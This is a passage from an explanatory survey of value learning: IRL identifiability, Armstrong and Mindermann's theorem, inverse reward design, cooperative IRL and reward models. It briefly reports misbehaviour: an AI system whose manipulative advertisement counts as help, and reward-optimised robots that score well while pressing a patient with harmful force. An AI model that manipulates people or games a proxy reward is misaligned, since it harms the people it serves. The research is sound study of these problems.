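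Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also mildly rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. An observer can't tell these explanations apart from one maze, but can do so by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer learns that y is rewarding and something about how its reward compares with that of x.

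Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over the environment could remove all experimental ambiguity. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it takes the gamble when the chance of the best state is 60 per cent but refuses at 50 per cent, its current state is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Offering 55 per cent next halves the interval. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer tolerates, so doubling the number of states adds only a few experiments.

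Because nobody has that much control over a person's surroundings, Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged more than 5, half the largest reward, even for the best combination of maze and method.

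In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that faces a series of tasks it does not choose and proposes how to do each one. If its proposal is noticeably worse than what the human would have done, the human demonstrates the right way. In their example, a car parks itself but boxes in the neighbouring cars, because its stated task omitted the courtesy that the human brings to all driving. The number of such mistakes cannot exceed a multiple of d² log(d/ε), whatever order the tasks come in. The machine may never discover the exact reward function. For example, if the same task comes up every day, it learns nothing new after the first demonstration, but it can copy what it saw.

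These results are encouraging about what different situations can reveal, but they require the person to behave optimally every time. In the gamble experiment, if a person misjudged one early offer, the search would move into the wrong half of the scale, and later questions would not correct the error.

### What noisy choices reveal

More recent theorems usually assume that the person follows the noisy-choice rule, applied to the long-run value of each action. The noise helps the observer in one respect, because the frequencies of the person's choices show how much better one action is than another, while an optimal agent's choices show only which action is best.

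*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends on the relative long-run values of the actions available in a state. Choices therefore can't reveal a change to the reward function that raises all of those values equally. Such a change, known as potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every move.

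A man walks to work by various routes, some of them through a park. If he received 5 extra units of reward for entering the park and lost 5 for leaving it, every route to the office would have the same total as before, ignoring discounting, so he would walk exactly as he does now. But a system that learned the altered rewards would represent him as someone who loves arriving in the park and hates leaving it. This does no harm while the paths stay the same. If somebody locked the park gates in the evening, a system designed to help him might keep him inside, where he has gained the 5 units and not yet lost them.

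*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) describes every reward function that fits a noisy agent of this kind. It also shows that an observer can identify the reward function, up to an added constant, from behaviour under the same reward function with two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the environments are sufficiently different, using the matrices that describe how actions change the state.

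Rolland and colleagues also found a case that can't be resolved however many experts are observed. Some variables, such as the weather, change regardless of what anyone does. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella when it rains. Her choices show that she prefers being dry to being wet, but not whether she likes rainy days, because nothing she does affects the rain. Adding a reward for rain changes the value of all her options equally. If she had a button that controlled the weather, she might press it, so her feeling about rain is a preference in Russell's sense. Much of what people care about, including the fate of strangers they cannot help, may be missing from their behaviour for the same reason.

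Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these limits and found ways to work within them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour determines rewards for actions only up to potential shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". If rewards depend only on the state, behaviour in suitable environments determines them up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones. It also proves that the reward can take any value in situations that the person's policy has no chance of producing.

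Some researchers choose among the remaining rewards by adding a preference of their own. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere or have a simple mathematical structure. Others no longer try to recover the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward function that would make a player respond to an opponent roughly as the true one would. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments can be usable in a new one, even when the reward isn't fully identified. This weaker goal is sensible for a machine that only has to act well. But both the old and new theorems on potential shaping assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions.

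### When nobody knows how rational the person is

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop the assumption that the observer knows how a person plans. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy, π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. They assume the observer knows the whole policy and the whole environment, and so can already predict everything the person will do. The only remaining task is to split the policy into its planner and its reward function.

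Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, so it can be paired with any reward function.

The tea drinker's eight teas in ten mornings fit a reward gap of 1.39 if β is 1, 0.69 if β is 2, and −1.39 if β is −1. The last case describes someone who prefers coffee but usually picks the drink she likes less. All three descriptions give her the same 80 per cent chance of choosing tea tomorrow, but a machine that accepted the last one would bring her coffee.

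Whether β is 1 or 2 may not matter much. If she is equally reliable in all her choices, the two values describe the same preferences in different units, and Amin and Singh would call the difference representational. The ambiguity becomes serious if her reliability varies. Suppose she also takes a window seat on eight train journeys out of ten. If she chooses drinks half asleep, with β at 0.5, and seats wide awake, with β at 2, the gap is 2.77 for tea and only 0.69 for the window, even though the two records look identical. The negative value is serious in every case because it reverses her preferences.

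New situations, which helped in the maze, don't necessarily help here, because the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already knows what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever a machine does without knowing the true reward function, there is some possible reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have on any reward function. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a machine would do so badly.

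### Why simplicity does not help

One objection is that a planner that ignores all rewards is an absurd theory of a person. Scientists prefer simple theories among the endless ones that fit their data, so perhaps the machine should choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy is 1,000 lines long. Any pair that fits her will produce the policy when the planner runs on the reward, which takes only a line or two more. No pair can therefore be much shorter than 1,000 lines, or it would give a shorter program for the policy. The silly pairs come very close to this minimum:

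- A planner that outputs the 1,000-line policy whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the woman in fact does and 0 for anything else. She is then perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does.
- The same pair with both signs reversed, so that she seeks the lowest immediate reward and hates everything she does.

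Any planner and reward function that produce the policy will still produce it if the reward function is negated and the planner is changed to negate the reward function it receives. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the code, so a preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair a sensible person would endorse is much more complex than the silly ones. A sensible pair has to include a detailed description of how biased people are. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what the chocolate was worth to someone, we must specify how much of the price was due to the digits. People also disagree about what is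 rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So a sensible pair contains information about whoever is judging, which the policy doesn't supply.

The proof about reversed signs would stand even if this claim were false. The claim depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the right pair had a one-character name, but designing it would require knowing the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures that also count a program's running time, and these did not help either.

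### Normative assumptions

To learn more, the observer needs normative assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be derived from observation alone. One example is that people usually choose what they like better. This assumption makes β positive, which rules out the possibility that the tea drinker secretly prefers coffee.

That assumption has exceptions. A smoker who is trying to give up may smoke on eight breaks out of ten, and the same rule would make smoking one of her values. The observer needs a further assumption to treat her resolution as better evidence of her values than her smoking. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give several examples of such assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry,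 and that this is not a good thing. This is so familiar that hardly anybody would think of writing it down. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A third is that a person's unconscious prejudices should be left out when working out what she would ideally want.

Suppose an AI system shows a man a manipulative advertisement and he buys the product. He may have rationally chosen something he wanted, or the advertisement may have overridden what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit everything he does, with or without the advertisement. A system designed to treat him as always rational will classify its own manipulation as helping him.

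Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the person might help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house and can lose only if he has four tens, which is unlikely, although he is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his manner that he does have the tens, and call to flatter him by losing. Both explanations fit her call because they differ in what she believes as well as what she wants, as with Ben's unopened cans. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, that would be evidence that she wants the money. But the observer would have to know which part of her thinking represented the cards, which is another problem of interpretation. It would be easier to watch what Alice does when she already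 knows Bob's hand, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret one another this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

### How people read one another

The theorem can seem to conflict with everyday experience. People regularly work out what their friends want, their friends often confirm it, and different observers tend to agree. If behaviour reveals nothing about values without further assumptions, it is hard to see how people do this.

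Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too. People can infer each other's values because they share normative assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way of getting it. On this view, their everyday success is evidence that these assumptions exist and work fairly well, but not that anyone could infer values without them.

This is a good answer, but if people all use roughly the same assumptions, a machine has something definite to learn. The answer also explains how engineers can supply normative assumptions by accident. Gorman and Armstrong note that programmers may put them into a system while correcting "obvious" errors or attaching "obvious" labels to data. The system then appears to have learned values from behaviour alone, when it also relied on the programmers' judgement.

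However, observers agree only to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Assumptions that work well for interpreting neighbours may also fail in circumstances no human has ever been in, where a powerful machine might have to apply them.

### How much an observer has to assume

The theorems show that an observer needs some normative assumptions, but not how many. One was enough to settle the sign of the tea drinker's preference. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) agree that an observer must specify something about how people ought to decide, but say it need not be perfect rationality.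 Their method holds some features of the decision-maker fixed and estimates others from behaviour, such as how flexible a doctor's decisions are or how optimistic her beliefs are.

Gorman and Armstrong are less hopeful about writing normative assumptions by hand. They think a complete list would be prohibitively complex, and that programmers would have to proceed by trial and error. This is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

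A machine might also learn the assumptions from other data. The theorem concerns a machine that has a policy, an environment and a preference for simpler explanations. It doesn't cover one that also has examples in which people have labelled a choice as a mistake or a purchase as regretted. Gorman and Armstrong therefore describe value learning as "at least semi-supervised", with the labelled examples serving as normative assumptions. Somebody must still assume that the people labelling are sincere and competent, but that one assumption could let the machine learn thousands of others that nobody has to write down.

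The theorem also does not support Montemayor's demand for a machine with attention and needs of its own. It applies to every observer, so an observer with human needs faces the same unlimited choice of planners and rewards as a machine does. Those needs may suggest good assumptions, but the theorem does not require the assumptions to come from needs.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

An observer's assumptions about how people choose may be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that most IRL algorithms assume people act optimally, follow the noisy-choice rule, or maximise reward while keeping their actions as varied as possible. Real people don't behave exactly in any of these ways.

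Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a learner's model of human behaviour are safe. They gave the learner unlimited data, so any remaining mistake had to come from the model. No error is safe if the model assumes optimal behaviour. With the noisy-choice model, only a wrong value of β is safe if the aim is to rank all possible policies correctly. A machine that assumes β is 2 when it is really 1 will halve every reward gap but still rank the policies correctly.

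With any other kind of error, the ranking can be wrong for at least some reward functions. For example, a student may care a great deal about an exam in June but give too little weight to anything so far off, and so spend April watching films. A machine that assumes she weighs the future properly will infer that she doesn't care much about the exam. A similar problem arises if the machine is wrong about what she noticed.

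In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the errors in the inferred reward can be when a guarantee fails. They concluded that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result covers actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any human model, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because the person departs from the model only at the precise actions in the dataset. For example, a driver might be quite likely to turn the wheel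 by 14.203 degrees and very unlikely to turn it by 14.202.

Their optimistic result excludes such people with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to choose vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the reward. Halving the model's error halves the bound, so work on better models of people would be worthwhile.

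The error bound depends heavily on the size of c. Suppose the tea drinker's true gap is 1.10. A model with β = 1 predicts that she will choose tea 75 per cent of the time, but she actually chooses it 80 per cent of the time. The machine will therefore infer a gap of 1.39, an error of 0.29. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.007. If no gap can be larger than 1.39, c is 0.16 and the bound is about 0.30, just above the actual error. But if gaps can be as large as 4.6, at which someone picks tea 99 times in 100, c falls to about 0.01 and the same divergence gives a bound of about 1.2. The bound is looser because when a person nearly always makes the same choice, her record contains little information about how strongly she prefers it.

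Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on simple grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They gave simulated players various biases, including one derived from recordings of real people. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is better evidence about ordinary human mistakes than a contrived driver is, although landing a toy spacecraft has a much clearer goal than most of what people do. Log-concavity can also fail in cases that are not contrived, such as a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe.

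Their guarantee concerns the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, not the harm a machine might do by acting on the difference. They chose this measure because no general bound on the harm is possible. A machine usually learns a reward function to use it somewhere new, and in some environments a small difference in rewards can lead to a large difference in results.

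## Inverse reward design and the context of a stated goal

A hand-written reward function, like a learned one, can fail in a new environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target over ground that she expects to be grass or dirt. She writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

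Their remedy, inverse reward design (IRD), treats the reward function Alice wrote (the proxy reward) as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition. The evidence covers only the situations she had in mind. Her test maps contained no lava, so adding a heavy penalty for lava to her reward function would not have changed the robot's behaviour on them. The robot can learn from her proxy that she prefers dirt to grass, but nothing about lava.

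Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret sentences. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An IRD robot likewise considers whether other proxies Alice could have written would have served her better on the maps she was using.

### Working back from the proxy

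The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour she truly likes in the training environment:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(v))

Here v is the proxy, w is the true reward function and M is the training environment. Both reward functions are lists of weights, one for each feature. φ(v) lists how much of each feature, such as steps or grass squares, the robot would collect on average in M if it pursued v. Multiplying each amount by its true weight and adding the results gives w·φ(v), the true reward of that behaviour. β measures how good Alice is at choosing proxies. The formula is the noisy-choice rule again, applied to a choice among reward functions.

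Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot gave w beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ(u)) over every proxy u Alice could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour reward functions that score all behaviour highly, even though these don't explain why Alice chose this proxy over the others.

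Suppose Alice's only test map offers a 4-step route with two grass squares and a 6-step route over dirt, and each step costs 1. She can write a proxy that ignores grass, which sends the robot across it, or one that penalises grass, which sends it round. She writes the second. If she doesn't really mind grass, the routes cost her 4 and 6, and with β at 1 she would write that proxy by mistake about 12 per cent of the time. If each grass square really costs her an extra 3, the routes cost 10 and 6, and she would write it about 98 per cent of the time. A robot that started with even odds should now put the probability that she minds grass at about 89 per cent.

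In this example Z(w) has only two terms. Real weights can take any value, so Alice could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. Z(w) also doesn't cancel out, because it differs between candidate values of w. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The other works out what the robot would do in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The second is reasonable because, on their account, a proxy is only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment. Even a written goal therefore becomes a kind of behavioural record, and has to be interpreted like one.

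### Whether to cross the lava

On a map without lava, the lava total in φ is zero under every proxy. Changing the lava weight in w then changes neither the numerator nor Z(w), so the robot's beliefs about lava stay the same after it sees the proxy.

Suppose the robot initially treated extra penalties of 0, 1 and 10 for crossing a lava square as equally likely. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes 8 steps and avoids it. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the short route's total is 4, 5 or 14, which averages 7.67, and the detour's total is always 8. A robot that minimises the average penalty crosses the lava, even though it assigns a one-in-three chance to the lava penalty being 10.

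Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, which discards the uncertainty that IRD provides. They therefore draw a set of reward functions from the robot's beliefs and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The worst case is 14 for the short route and 8 for the detour, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

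The robot is cautious partly because of the possibilities it started with. If its designers had left out the extra cost of 10, the worst case for the short route would have been 5, and the cautious robot would have crossed too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that worst-case planning would also make their robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things.

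A planner that looks for the worst case also needs a reference point to compare each option with, because rewards are relative. If the designers describe the options so that one of them always scores zero, the robot will choose it unless another option is better under every reward function it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the robot's typical behaviour in the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

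### Tests on simulated ground

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. They recorded the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square, and compared IRD with a robot that pursued the proxy literally. There were four versions:

- The robot had a separate detector for each kind of ground, including lava, but the proxy's weight on lava was arbitrary.
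- The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square. A program fitted the proxy to these using 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target.
- The robot ran the raw measurements through a classifier that could answer only "grass", "dirt" or "target", and the proxy gave a reward to each answer.

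IRD robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. With two sensors, IRD gave the robot no reason to trust one over the other, so it headed for the target that both sensors indicated. Results were about as good with raw measurements as with ready-made detectors, which is the most impressive finding, since the robot had no predefined category for lava. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which could mislabel a lava square as the target before any reasoning about rewards began.

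These tests show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxies at random for the first two versions and set the rewards for the other two themselves. They left studies with human participants, and models of designers who make systematic mistakes, to later work.

### Lava that looks like red sand

Now suppose the robot's sensors can't tell lava from harmless red sand and register both as "red ground", and that Alice's test map had red sand on it, with the same choice between a 4-step route across one red square and an 8-step detour. She could write a proxy that ignores red ground or one that penalises it heavily, and she sensibly chooses the first.

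With β at 1, she would write that proxy about 98 per cent of the time if red ground carried no extra penalty, and about 95 per cent of the time if the extra penalty were 1. If it were 10, she would want the detour, and would write that proxy only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The robot began by giving each of the three penalties a probability of one third. After seeing the proxy, it gives them probabilities of about 51 per cent, 49 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

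When the robot reaches the lava, it expects a total penalty of about 4.5 for the short route, although the true penalty is 14. The detour's penalty is 8, so a robot that minimises the average penalty crosses the lava. The cautious robot will probably cross as well. If it draws a hundred reward functions from its beliefs, there is an 88 per cent chance that none of them includes the penalty of 10. The worst total it considers for the short route is then 5, which is still lower than the detour's. A few more maps with red sand would make the penalty of 10 even rarer in the draws.

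The robot has good evidence about red ground, and the lava counts as red ground, so the robot no longer hedges. A more accurate calculation of Z(w) wouldn't help. The robot needs a feature that separates lava from other red ground, or at least some sign that this square is unlike the ones Alice tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related failure. If the robot represented terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those three numbers would come close to what Alice wants.

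### When the person knows that the machine is learning

Alice writes her proxy expecting the robot to follow it literally. If she knew the robot would interpret her, she might do something different. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied this situation. Its title is the original name for Russell's assistance games.

In a cooperative IRL game, a person and a robot share a reward that depends on a quantity θ, which only the person knows. The robot's later choices affect that reward, so both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, even though neither was given teaching or learning as a goal.

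In the game with paperclips and staples, θ is the share of value that belongs to paperclips. A person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The earlier example, with paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55, falls just inside that range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that doing what an expert would do alone is not always the best way to teach, even if the robot expects the person to do that.

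Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot round a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that area is. A teacher visits other good areas on the way. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from the teacher did better than those that learned from the expert. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned. The best joint solution also assumes that the person and robot agree on their policies beforehand, which the researchers admit is infeasible with real people.

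Real people do teach when asked to. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviews an experiment in which some people did a task while others showed how to do it, and an IRL program inferred the reward better from the people who were showing. Teaching well takes extra work. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so a plain demonstration may be easier. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger games solvable and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational, though whatever the robot assumes about the person instead may still be wrong.

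### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is teaching. In its example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and wants to find out about grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone walk on the pavement. It lowers the probability to one third if it assumes she isn't teaching, and to zero if it assumes she is. If she wasn't teaching, the second assumption has made the robot certain that grass is forbidden when her choice was only weak evidence of that.

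The opposite mistake is safer. Milli and Dragan prove that a robot which overlooks teaching does at least as well as a robot which imagines it:

1. With a teacher, a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well as it would with an ordinary person, since the teacher chooses actions that help it.
2. With an ordinary person, that robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, since its model of her is correct.

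They then used data from 60 people who moved through small grids in which three colours of tile could each be safe or dangerous. Some were told to earn points for themselves, and others were told that a learner would watch them. As the proof predicts, the robot did worse when it wrongly assumed someone was teaching than when it failed to recognise teaching. More surprisingly, assuming that people were teaching didn't help even when they were trying to teach. The robot was slightly less accurate with that assumption, though the difference was not statistically significant.

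One reason is that only 70.0 per cent of the would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary model. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90 per cent. It was still more accurate than the other robot in simulation, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

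Milli and Dragan also found that a human model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. Suppose only one goal ever leads people to take a certain action. A model that badly underestimates how often they take it will predict poorly, but when the action does occur, the model still identifies the goal correctly. Another model may predict that action well but predict poorly the actions that several goals could explain, which are the cases where inference is difficult. This counts against judging an interpretation only by how well it predicts the choices in a record.

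### Asking designers for better evidence

Later work on IRD has mostly tried to improve what the designer gives the robot. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate proxy for each environment and used the IRD formula to combine them. In studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this took people 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single reward function for all the environments, and the results lost 69.8 per cent less reward in new environments. It helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. However, Ratner and colleagues needed a correct answer to score against, so they showed participants the desired path and asked for a reward function that would produce it, rather than asking them to express their own wishes.

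He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot look for situations the designer may have overlooked. Before the robot goes into use, it picks the environment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, shows the designer what it would do there, and asks for a revised proxy. In a simplified driving task with 14 robotics experts, this method produced cars that broke fewer rules than when the environments were random or had the most traffic. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward function caused a crash.

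This is a good answer to the original lava problem, because a designer who sees the robot drive into lava will add a penalty. If the penalty requires a new feature, the method reinterprets all her earlier proxies with that feature included. But the robot can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan say that their method works best when these environments include everything the robot will later encounter, and that otherwise it may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

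### Assistance on a larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to infer from the person's actions what to build. The researchers train one network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

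Its success depended on the model of human behaviour. Models that chose actions to maximise reward, including one close to the noisy-choice rule, predicted real players badly and built far too fast. After three minutes, the noisy-choice model had finished 79 per cent of a house, while people had finished 25 per cent. The best results came from combining planning with imitation of five recorded players.

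Real participants then built the same house with different helpers. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. This is strong evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour when it has a good model of the human and knows what form the goal takes. In this experiment, every goal was an arrangement of ten kinds of block, and each correct block earned one point, so the assistant never had to discover that something other than blocks mattered.

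Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, extending the method to chatbots, using written task descriptions as the goals and language models to play the user and the judge.

### Language models that write reward functions

Language models can now do much of the designer's work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. A robot trains on each, and the model uses the results to revise the best one. In one round of a button-pressing task, the success rates of eight reward functions ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

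This process has a similar name to IRD, but it usually searches for a reward function that scores well and doesn't infer what the designer meant by the score. The difference shows on a benchmark for humanoid robots, where 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the researchers, but some failures are clear without a larger panel. A robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The score left out something its designers cared about, as Alice's proxy left out lava.

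Other systems are closer to IRD in some respects. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to work backwards from expert demonstrations to a reward function written as readable code, so a person can inspect it and notice that it leaves out force. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) measures uncertainty about pieces of the code a model writes to choose which existing pieces to reuse. This makes the search more efficient, but uncertainty about code isn't the same as uncertainty about what a person wants.

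A language model may well know that lava is dangerous, but it can use that knowledge only if the reward function can represent lava. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) instructs the model to use only variables that the programmers have already defined for the environment. If the only relevant variable is "red ground", the model can't write a penalty for lava without also penalizing red sand.

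### How far this answers the critics

IRD incorporates the critics' first point, that a record has no fixed meaning apart from its context. The same proxy supports different conclusions depending on the maps Alice used. The robot can even recognise that she ignored lava because her maps had none, not because she was indifferent to it. It does this without any needs of its own, which is some evidence against Montemayor's claim that only a creature with needs can tell what was relevant to someone.

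But the designers do most of the interpreting beforehand. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot already knows which proxies Alice could have chosen and how she expected it to behave, and someone has specified the features in advance. The assumption that she tends to choose good proxies is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because her choice would be just as consistent with her choosing bad ones on purpose. Built-in assumptions like these are the weakest kind of interpretive grasp described earlier.

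IRD also assumes that Alice has a true reward function. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) relaxes this slightly by allowing that a designer with almost no time is unsure which specification matches her preferences, but it assumes that she could work it out given enough time. That is plausible for preferences about grass and dirt, but less plausible when someone has to live with a choice before she knows whether she would stand by it.

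The robot's account of the context can also be wrong. Suppose one of Alice's test maps has a flower bed in the corner, and she doesn't notice the robot driving over it because she is watching the target. Under the IRD formula, the robot assumes she took everything in the training environment into account, so it concludes that she doesn't mind losing the flowers. To avoid this mistake, it would need to know what she was looking at as well as what was on the map.

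## Preference learning from comparisons and ratings

People who couldn't write a reward function for a good answer can usually still say which of two answers they prefer. Preference learning uses such comparisons, or ratings, to infer a reward function, so nobody has to state the goal or demonstrate it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, note that comparisons require less expertise than demonstrations and less precision than numerical scores. Companies use the method to tune chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *When Your AIs Deceive You*).

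### From comparisons to a trained system

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes in an answer, or a recording of what a robot did, and gives it a score. The scores are meaningless at first, because the network starts with random settings. Training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers B to A:

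P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r is the score. This is the noisy-choice rule for two options, with β fixed at 1.

Suppose the network gives answer A a score of 0.5 and answer B a score of 1, and a rater prefers B. The formula puts the probability of that choice at 62 per cent. The training program adjusts the network to raise B's score and lower A's, making the choice more probable. The push on each score is proportional to the remaining 38 per cent, so a comparison that the network already predicts confidently changes it very little. The program goes through all the comparisons many times and stops when the network's predictions on a held-back set no longer improve.

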